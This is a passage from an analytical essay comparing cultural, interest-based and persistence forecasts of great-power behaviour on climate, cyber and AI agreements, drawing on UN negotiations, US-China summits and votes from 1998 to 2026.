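The theory of competing subcultures does much better because it predicts a reversal when a different group takes charge. A simple rule that Democratic presidents join and Republican presidents leave would have correctly predicted every decision on Paris. It would have failed in 1992, when a Republican president joined the convention, and in 1997, when every Democratic senator who voted backed the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The parties had not yet divided over climate. Using the rule also requires predicting elections, and most forecasters expected Hillary Clinton to win in 2016.

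A forecast that the American position on Paris would stay the same from one year to the next would usually have been right, since the position changed only three times after 2016. But a forecast that each new president would keep the last one's position would have been wrong every time. Obama made reversal easier by accepting the agreement without a Senate vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2017) notes. Senate approval does not fully protect an agreement, though, since Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved.

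### How far the lesson carries to AI

China's move towards outside review of its emissions is encouraging for anyone who wants to verify an AI agreement, but emissions reviews are much less dangerous to a country than AI inspections would be. A foreign expert who studies a power station's coal use learns little that would help in a war, while an inspector in a data centre could learn much more. China resisted outside checks in 2009, when they threatened few military secrets, and it has stronger reasons to resist them for AI. The prospect of less smog and more solar exports also gave Beijing reasons to accept limits on emissions. There is no obvious equivalent for a cap on AI training, though fear of an AI accident could become one.

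Cheating on a climate agreement is also easier to detect than cheating on an AI agreement. Satellites can observe power stations and measure some of the gases they emit, and trade and production statistics include fuel. Even so, Chinese statisticians discovered in 2015 that the country had been burning up to 17 percent more coal a year than earlier figures showed. An error of that size matters little in a single year, because the climate responds to emissions over decades. A company that secretly trained a much more capable model could change the balance of power before anyone noticed. Governments can therefore accept weaker checks on emissions than they would want for AI.

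American reversals might do more damage to an AI agreement than they have done to the Paris Agreement. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement must give a year's notice, and other countries can keep cutting emissions in the meantime, partly for their own benefit. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, a government that stopped at the agreed limit could lose an eight-month lead, like America's over China, before its rival had formally left. Chinese negotiators have seen the United States join and leave the Paris Agreement twice, so they have good reason to ask whether it would stay in an AI agreement after the next election, even if they trust the president who signs it.

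## Evidence from cyber negotiations

Cyber negotiators face many of the problems that an AI agreement would pose. The software that tests a network for weaknesses can also break into it, and new techniques appear faster than anyone can draft rules. An inspector who could count an intelligence agency's hacking tools would also learn how to defeat them. Cultural explanations also look strongest in cyber talks, because Russia and the United States have disagreed since 1998 about what the talks are for.

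### Two names for the problem

American officials speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and data from intruders, while Russian and Chinese officials speak of information security, which also covers what people read. Under the Russian definition, a foreign website that urges Russians to protest can be as much of an attack as a virus in a power station.

Russia introduced a resolution on information technology and international security at the United Nations in 1998, and the General Assembly passed it without a vote. The next year Russia proposed principles and listed the main threats, including the use of information to undermine another state's political system. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, traces these ideas to the generals of FAPSI, Russia's electronic intelligence agency. Vladislav Sherstyuk,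 a former KGB officer who became FAPSI's director in 1998, later oversaw the drafting of the information security doctrine that President Putin approved in 2000.

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct in the United Nations document *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (2011). The code would have committed governments to curbing information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Citizens could seek and spread information as long as they obeyed national laws.

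The sponsors, now including Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, softened the code in 2015. McKune compared the two versions line by line and found that the sponsors had removed the mention of the spiritual and cultural environment. They had also replaced a reference to national laws with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, although the new text emphasized the restrictions that the covenant permits. They had added a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs, and a clause against countries that exploit a "dominant position" in technology. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

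### The cybercrime convention

Russia was also seeking a treaty on crime. Between 1997 and 2001 it helped draft the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which defines offences such as illegal access and computer fraud and requires its members to help one another's police. Russia was the only member of the Council never to sign it. Its diplomats objected to Article 32, which in some cases lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government.

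Alexander Seger, a former secretary of the committee that oversees the convention, doubts that this was the real reason. He points out in Just Security that the G8 countries had agreed on the same provision in Moscow in 1999. But Russia did have a grievance from 2000, when FBI agents who had caught two Russian hackers used the hackers' passwords to copy evidence from computers in Russia. The Russian security service, the FSB, later opened a criminal case against one of the agents.

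In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start work on the global treaty that Russia wanted. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that the Russian draft would have criminalised incitement to "subversive" activities and the use of digital data to mislead people. Other delegations rejected nearly all of this. The convention that the Assembly adopted in December 2024 takes its core from the Budapest Convention but omits Article 32.

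Russia also fought the word "cybercrime" and won a compromise, a 33-word title that includes both "Cybercrime" and "Information and Communications Technology Systems". The objection was fairly new. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* quotes the FSB's 2016 announcement of the first Russian draft, which called it a convention on combating cybercrime.

Russia and China signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, the first day it was open for signature. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) lists 96 signatories and three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, as of 4 December 2026. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States has not signed. A State Department spokesperson told The Record at the time of the signing ceremony that the United States "continues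 to review the treaty", but Pavlova and colleagues think it is unlikely to join.

Russia has signed a treaty made largely of provisions it had refused for 24 years, while the United States is staying out, even though the treaty repeats much of the Budapest Convention, which it ratified in 2006. This seems to be good evidence for the cultural forecast that Russia accepts only texts it helped shape, but a government that didn't care who proposed the treaty might also have signed, for two reasons. Russia got rid of the article it disliked, and it got another chance to add what it still wanted, because the Assembly agreed to negotiate a protocol on further crimes. Russia and Egypt have already submitted proposals, and governments will discuss the protocol in January 2027.

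American policy on the UN Cybercrime Convention changed with the administration, as it did on climate. President Biden's diplomats helped to negotiate the treaty and let it pass without a vote, while President Trump's only observed the latest talks on how to run it. Those talks, in January 2026, broke down over how far outside groups such as human rights organisations may take part (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

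### National tradition or fear of overthrow

A government may want to control what its people read out of tradition or out of fear of losing power. McKune favours the second explanation, as do Pavlova and colleagues, and Chinese officials give it some support. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council Information Office says that no country should use technology to "instigate color revolutions". The term refers to the mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005.

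Russia's partners are better evidence of its motives than its speeches are. The co-sponsors of its 2023 proposal for a UN convention on information security were Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. Moscow backed the governments of North Korea and Nicaragua during the Cold War, but the two countries' national traditions have little in common with Russia's or with each other's. All of these governments, however, jailed their opponents. Some may have co-sponsored the proposal as a favour to a patron, which would also be a matter of interest rather than culture.

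Taiwan is also hard to explain with a theory of national tradition. Its government shared much of China's cultural inheritance and censored the press heavily under martial law, which ended in 1987. Once its leaders had to win free elections, they gave up most of that control. The change of political system evidently brought this about despite centuries of shared tradition. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, however, so it has no negotiating record to compare with Beijing's.

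The best evidence for strategic culture is how long the Russian position has lasted. In 1972 the Soviet Union asked the UN for a convention to stop states from broadcasting satellite television into other countries without permission. The United States cast the only vote against starting work on principles for such broadcasts. The 1998 resolution came from the government of Boris Yeltsin, who faced a hostile press and contested elections. The Communist Party had fallen by then, but KGB-trained officers were still writing the policy. This fits Twomey's finding that security services pass on a culture more reliably than nations do. Self-interest could also explain the position, since an intelligence agency gains budget and authority when the government treats foreign information as a threat.

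Culture and commercial interest could also both explain the American position. Free speech is an American tradition, and an open internet has made American companies very rich. One episode supports the cultural explanation. In 2003 the Council of Europe added a protocol to the Budapest Convention that criminalises racist and xenophobic material online. Allies had written it and no rival stood to gain, yet the United States has never signed because its constitution protects much of that speech. Measures of American commercial or military power would not have predicted this refusal, though it could be attributed to law rather than culture.

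### Agreement and breakdown at the UN

The UN has run a separate set of talks on how states themselves should behave online. Six groups of government experts met between 2004 and 2021. Russia also got the UN to set up a working group open to all members, and a second one followed. All of these groups worked by consensus.

| Talks | Ended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First expert group | 2005 | No report |
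| Second expert group | 2010 | A short report calling for more dialogue |
| Third expert group | 2013 | International law, including the UN Charter, applies online |
| Fourth expert group | 2015 | Eleven voluntary norms, such as not damaging another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime |
| Fifth expert group | 2017 | No report |
| First working group | March 2021 | All UN members endorse the earlier agreements |
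| Sixth expert group | May 2021 | More detail on the norms and on international law |
| Second working group | July 2025 | A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism |

Russia wanted the first group to lead to a treaty. According to Pavlova and colleagues, the United States then prevented one by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms and confidence-building measures. According to the Chinese white paper, however, the UN's norms are based on the code of conduct that China and Russia submitted in 2011. Both sides want credit for the norms because the norms demand little of them.

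Experts from the three powers agreed in June 2015, but the next group failed to agree in June 2017. The powers' national cultures did not change between those dates, so a theory that predicts agreement from culture has to predict the same result in both years. The balance of power barely changed either, so structural realism has the same problem. The quality of relations also predicts agreement poorly. The experts agreed in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, and in 2021, a few months after the US government discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into its departments through the software company SolarWinds.

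The text did change. In 2013 and 2015 the experts said that international law applied to cyberspace without saying much about how. In 2017 the United States wanted the report to spell out the right of self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war. Those rules matter most to a country that can trace an attack and retaliate, and the United States could do both better than any other country. The Cuban expert objected publicly that the text would legitimise military action in response to hacking, and Russia and China objected on similar grounds. In 2021 the experts mentioned the law of war, but added that its principles in no way encouraged conflict.

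Interest models based on what a state would give up under a particular agreement therefore fit this evidence best. A forecaster in 2016 who knew what the Americans planned to ask for had good reason to expect trouble. The 2021 agreements are harder to explain, because Russia and China accepted a milder form of something they had just refused. Johnston's theory of social influence offers one explanation for the March agreement, since they would have had to refuse in front of the entire UN. It explains the May agreement less well, because only 25 experts were in the room.

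A persistence forecast, that each group would end as the previous one had, would have been right only four times out of seven, while always predicting agreement would have been right six times. States will usually sign a voluntary text that repeats what they have already said, and delegates will cut whatever prevents agreement. For example, China demanded the removal of a paragraph on states' responsibility for hackers who operate from their territory, and delegates cut it from the July 2025 report.

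Russia still wants a cyber treaty, and its lawyers argue that the law of war can't simply be extended to cyberspace. Yet its delegates in Geneva have insisted that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons and that a treaty is unnecessary. A single Russian attitude to law can't explain both arguments. Russia's interests can explain them if it expects a cyber treaty to constrain stronger rivals and a weapons treaty to constrain its own army. Only the looser form of the cultural account is also consistent with both arguments, since Russia would write the cyber treaty and other states would write the weapons treaty.

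### The Obama–Xi commitment of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Until then, China had denied any such theft. When the security company Mandiant attributed years of it to a unit of the Chinese army in February 2013, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the accusation irresponsible and unprofessional. Chinese officials also rejected the American distinction between spying for the state, which every country does, and spying for companies. The distinction struck them as hypocritical after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in June 2013.

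This is a hard case for the cultural account of China, which implies that officials who remember the unequal treaties should refuse to accept an American rule under an American threat. The United States made its threat openly. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and at the end of August the press reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate, and China accepted the distinction it had rejected. Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama kept up the threat even while announcing the deal.

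Sanctions explain the timing much better than culture does. The promise also committed the governments to little. It did not cover military or political espionage, including operations like the recent theft of 21.5 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, and it included no inspections. The governments agreed instead to answer each other's requests for help and to hold talks twice a year.

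Chinese sensitivities did show in the form of the promise. Both governments made it in the same words, although the Americans insisted that they had never done what it ruled out. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama presented it as a response to "cyber economic espionage", while Xi placed it under a "joint fight against cyber crimes", in which China was a partner rather than the accused.

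Whether China kept its word is a separate question, and the evidence is disputed. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company believed were working from China or in its interests. It identified 262 break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that FireEye's figures showed a 90 percent fall in break-ins over two years, and that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

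But the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. If the decline was steady, break-ins would already have been down by about three quarters when the presidents met. FireEye gives several possible causes: the indictments and the threat of sanctions, the exposure of Chinese hackers in public reports, and Xi's own reforms, which centralised military hacking and stopped officers from using state resources for private business. The indictments and the reforms both fit the date well, and a graph of break-ins can't separate their effects.

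The figures don't measure theft for commercial advantage, either. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the deal. In several cases FireEye saw no data leave the network, and in others the hackers were after navigation software or military projects, which a state may want for its own defence. A fall in detected break-ins can also mean the hackers have become better at hiding. Some hackers had found other targets. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky told Reuters of a flurry of Chinese-language espionage against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, according to the longer version of the story that NDTV carried.

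By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The United States had already put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, China had less to lose by cheating once the good relations the deal was meant to protect were gone. That would explain why China kept its promise for a while and then broke it, but American companies had started reporting new intrusions before the tariffs, so it may be only part of the reason.

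### Words, forums and signatures

Strategic culture may predict a state's language and preferred forum better than it predicts what the state will sign. In each of these disputes, someone who knew the Russian and Chinese doctrines could have predicted the language their diplomats would use and the kind of body they would want to meet in. The same knowledge would have been much less help in predicting that Russia would sign a cybercrime treaty without the content crimes it had asked for, or that China would accept a US-backed rule in Washington, outside the UN.

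The claim about forums is the weaker of the two. Russia and China prefer the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and many developing countries share their resentment of Western dominance. The United States prefers smaller groups of allies, or bodies that include companies and experts as well as governments. In 1950, the United States had a reliable majority in the Assembly and wanted it to act when the Security Council could not, while the Soviet Union insisted on the Council, where it had a veto. Both countries changed their preference as former colonies joined the Assembly, which suggests that they chose forums based on the votes they expected to get.

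Strategic culture is better at predicting the vocabulary governments use, although they change their wording to win support, as in the revised code of 2015 and the FSB's draft of 2016. Even for vocabulary, it is hard to improve on a forecast that governments will keep using the same terms. A forecaster who knew nothing about the KGB would usually have been right to expect Russia to keep talking about "information security" after 1998.

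A fair test therefore needs a new subject, on which no government can simply repeat an earlier position. Before the talks begin, the forecaster would predict the terms each state will insist on, the forum it will propose and whether it will sign, and later score the three predictions separately. If culture mainly affects language, the predictions about terms should come true much more often than those about signing. The forecaster should also identify in advance a forum where the state would be outvoted, because the expected vote could not explain a preference for that forum.

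## What the great powers have done on AI agreements, 2023 to 2026

A fair test of strategic culture needs a subject on which governments have no earlier positions to repeat. AI comes close, because they had few when the talks began in 2023. Since then, the United States and China have each had to decide whether to sign seven summit declarations. The UN General Assembly has voted several times on military AI, and American and Chinese leaders have made promises to each other. None of these declarations, votes or promises has limited what a company may train or opened a data centre to foreign inspection.

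### Seven summit declarations

Governments have held two series of summits on AI. One deals with civilian AI and began at Bletchley Park in Britain. The other, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague.

| Summit | Date | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (REAIM) | February 2023 | Military | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Civilian | Signed | Signed |
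| Seoul, ministers' statement | May 2024 | Civilian | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul (REAIM) | September 2024 | Military | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris | February 2025 | Civilian | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña (REAIM) | February 2026 | Military | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Civilian | Signed | Signed |

The Dutch and British hosts did not invite Russia, and Russia did not sign in Paris, so its UN votes are better evidence of its position.

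The United States signed all four declarations under President Biden but only one of three under President Trump. In Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement calling for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A year later, at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. American culture hadn't changed since Biden's diplomats signed the previous REAIM text, and the American lead in AI had hardly changed, so the change of president is the obvious explanation, as it is on climate.

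The New Delhi summit is the exception. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, yet the United States signed the declaration. The declaration described its initiatives as voluntary, so signing committed the United States to almost nothing. But the same administration had refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also nonbinding.

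China signed three of the four civilian texts and one of the three military ones. Material interest could explain the difference, since the Chinese army wants AI and civilian declarations do not restrict the army. But China also sent a delegation to Seoul in May 2024 and declined to sign the ministers' statement there, which was not binding. The statement included a request for governments to work out when risks from AI become severe, which went slightly further than the Bletchley Declaration.

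### Votes at the United Nations

In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Breaking Defense reports that the vote was 164 to five with eight abstentions, and that the United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.

Chinese diplomats say they support a ban on autonomous weapons, but they count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is running. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban and still build nearly everything its generals are likely to ask for. This position fits an explanation based on China's interests better than one based on a peaceful tradition.

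Russia voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, as a persistence forecast predicts. The United States voted in favour in the first two years and against in 2025, a change that again coincided with a change of president, as Trump had returned to office.

A vote in December 2024 is harder to explain by national interest. The Netherlands and South Korea had proposed a resolution on AI in the military domain, which affirmed that international law applies and asked governments for their views. The United States and China were among the 159 states in favour, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution did not restrict Russia's military, so if Russia had considered only what it would give up by agreeing, it should have voted in favour. The cultural account, in which Russia resists rules that others have written, correctly predicts its opposition.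 This vote is some of the best evidence in the AI record that strategic culture affects states' positions.

Russia's interests could still explain its position. Russia wants military AI discussed in Geneva, where it can block any result, and the resolution opened a second discussion in New York, where it can't. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with Russia and China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Other countries had led the work on that proposal too, but the panel deals only with civilian AI. Russia's objections therefore seem to depend more on whether a text concerns weapons than on who wrote it.

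In late 2025 Russia and the United States also voted against a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. If Moscow cares most about its standing as a great power, it should be more open to arguments about nuclear stability than to arguments about human dignity. The vote counts only weakly against that prediction, because Mexico, a non-nuclear state, led the resolution and was telling nuclear powers how to run their arsenals instead of treating them as guardians of world order.

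Civilian resolutions have met less opposition. The Assembly adopted an American text on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote in March 2024, and a Chinese text on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in the same way that July. The two governments co-sponsored each other's resolutions. In July 2025 Russia and China signed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India and South Africa. Russia does sign texts that it helped to write, but it also had to give up nothing to sign this one, so the statement doesn't show that Russia signed because it was a co-author.

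### Refused in Seoul, accepted in Lima

According to Fortune (2024), the declaration of the second REAIM summit, the "Blueprint for Action", stated that it was essential to keep "human control and involvement for all actions" related to the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi met Biden in Lima. The two presidents agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

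The Lima wording was narrower than the blueprint's, which covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. A general who wants software to sift radar and satellite data for signs of an attack might object to the blueprint's wording but could still accept that a human makes the final decision. The blueprint also covered many non-nuclear military uses of AI. An interest model can therefore explain both Chinese decisions by what each text restricted.

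A cultural account can also explain China's choices in Lima and Seoul. In Lima, Xi made a joint statement with the American president as an equal, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of many signatories to a statement organised by an American ally. Johnston's theory of social influence explains the choices less well, since it implies that a state will find it harder to refuse in front of nearly a hundred governments than in private. A diplomat could test whether culture or the breadth of the Seoul nuclear sentence better explains the refusal by offering Beijing the same sentence in a joint statement with Washington. If China refused again, the breadth would seem to be the problem.

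The Lima pledge changed little in practice. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the pledge did not come from concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. The US Defense Department had already committed to human control in October 2022. Yet CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says that the pledge took "a year of grinding diplomacy". A forecaster who knew only that an agreement would require little of either government could have guessed that they would reach one, but would probably have expected it sooner.

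### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but the White House emphasised commercial deals and Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship.

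The first concrete proposal came during preparations for Xi's return visit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September and suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump's public statements were different, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. He told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

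The US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, although someone who followed only Trump's speeches would have predicted that nothing would come of the summit. The Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the White House version is in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two versions describe the purpose of the dialogue in the same words, except for the name of the technology.

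| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. Strategic culture predicted each side's vocabulary fairly well in cyber negotiations. It would not have predicted the American term here, because Trump chose it out of personal preference and had only recently begun to use it in public.

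Neither government has said what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. Kratsios warned in a post, quoted by Stan, that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

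On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen, the US government tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there might pass them on. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

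Reuters also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's own department was negotiating with China about AI risks while helping to restrict China's access to chips. This counts against reading the timing as a sign that one part of the American government was undermining another. Structural realism easily explains both policies, because the incident channel did not affect America's lead and the rule protected it.

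Beijing accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and repeated his call for cooperation on AI. If Chinese officials want political trust before technical cooperation, China should have cut off talks, as it did with talks on reducing military risks after quarrels with the United States in 1999 and 2024. But China was hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week and wanted to prolong a truce over tariffs, so it had material reasons to avoid a break.

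The two governments' accounts of Shenzhen differ more than their accounts of September. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the guardrails as "minimum" rather than "joint". On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to multilateral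 rules but not to a bilateral understanding with Xi.

The most important claim came from Bessent on American television the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. The first version could restrict both armies considerably, because it would cover even a drone choosing a single target. The last would restrict almost nothing, since generals are unlikely to let software start a war anyway.

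An American official says China made the commitment, but Xinhua's account of the meeting omits it, so for now it is safest to attribute the claim to that official. Xi's words about human control in Xinhua's account are broad enough to include weapons but do not mention them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the commitment would work.

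Bessent also said that the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Roytburg had named looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September. As a structural realist would expect, Washington has not offered to loosen the controls in exchange for concessions on AI. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. If that continues, looser controls will become less valuable to Beijing.

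### Scoring the record

Most of this record does little to test the prediction table, because no government has asked another to accept AI inspections or a binding cap on training. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments, but he doesn't represent a state. The United States and China agreed to an incident channel, but the two theories and persistence all predicted this, so the agreement doesn't favour one over the others.

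That leaves the seven summit declarations, on which the United States and China made 14 decisions in total. The interest column of the table predicts a signature every time, because signing has almost no downside. The cultural column also predicts a signature unless the wording offends a country's sense of rank or sovereignty, but no scholar appears to have identified an offending phrase in advance.

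| Rule | Forecast | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap texts get signatures | Both sign every time | 9 of 14 |
| Persistence | Each repeats its answer from the previous summit in the same series | 4 of 10 |
| President's party, United States only | Democrats sign and Republicans refuse | 6 of 7 |
| Subject, China only | China signs civilian texts and refuses military ones | 5 of 7 |

Predicting that each state would repeat its previous choice gives only ten forecasts for the summits, because the first summit in each series had no predecessor. This method did worse than tossing a coin on those ten, but it was always right about Russia's votes against the autonomous weapons resolutions. Assuming that states sign texts demanding little of them also worked poorly. Putting 90% on every signature would have given a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

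The rule about the president's party did best, and it comes from the climate record, so it wasn't devised to fit these summits. Even so, coin tosses would get at least six of the seven decisions right about one time in 16, and the three decisions under Trump were hardly independent because they came from one administration. The rule about China is less impressive because it comes from the same seven decisions it is supposed to predict. Coin tosses would do as well nearly one time in four.

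The five refusals are the interesting part of the record, because the texts required so little that no government would be expected to refuse. Something other than the written obligations must have deterred the governments that did. A government may not want to endorse the forum or give the host a success, or it may want to show voters that it rejects foreign rules. Some of these motives are cultural and others are ordinary politics, and knowing whether a government signed isn't enough to tell which was at work.

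### Behind in the race, or worried?

Chinese leaders have called for international cooperation on AI safety more consistently than Trump has. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants rules because it is behind and hopes to slow the leading country down. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators made a similar argument about the United States in July 2026, claiming that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead.

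Neither the September text nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen contains a request for a common cap on training, which China should be seeking if Dodge and Hochberg were right. China's largest initiative is about spreading AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

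China still appears to be acting out of self-interest, but its interest is in getting chips and gaining customers and allies. If so, it will support talks and declarations but oppose any safety rule that would justify export controls or restrict open-weight models. This explanation fits China's record better than the idea that it wants to slow everyone down.

Chinese officials may also be worried about AI itself. A government framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's dangers, and Xi has used similar language at home and abroad. Since August 2023, companies have needed official approval before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Such rules are better evidence of concern than a speech because they cost Chinese companies money. But regulators check mainly for politically unwelcome content, so the rules show more clearly that the Communist Party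 fears losing control of information than that it fears a catastrophe.

Beijing's treatment of open-weight models, however, suggests that it isn't very afraid of misuse. It could restrict their release without anyone else's agreement, but it has let Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open models in the world. Perhaps officials think the benefits outweigh the danger, or that today's models aren't yet dangerous enough to restrict.

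Both motives are probably present, and so far they have rarely required different actions. They would if China had to give something up. If China offered to delay releasing its strongest open models until officials had tested them, and didn't ask for chips in return, a wish to catch up would be a poor explanation. The same would be true if China kept supporting limits after its companies had caught up.

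### Forecasts of an agreement

Several people publicly predicted what Washington and Beijing would agree on. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that any agreement would be "low-hanging fruit" and that nuclear command was an ideal candidate. He said even "the craziest dictator" could probably accept that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute also spoke of low-hanging fruit in Readly's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), which reports that the meeting produced no formal agreement on the subject. Washington and Beijing reached one a year later in Lima.

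Whether Wang and Morris were right depends on the deadline, which neither stated. A forecast giving a nuclear pledge an 80% chance would have a squared error of 0.64, a very poor result, if the deadline was the end of 2023, but only 0.04 if it was the end of 2024. Their reasoning was sound in either case. They identified the subject of the pledge by asking what would require the smallest concessions from both governments, and needed no theory of Chinese or American culture.

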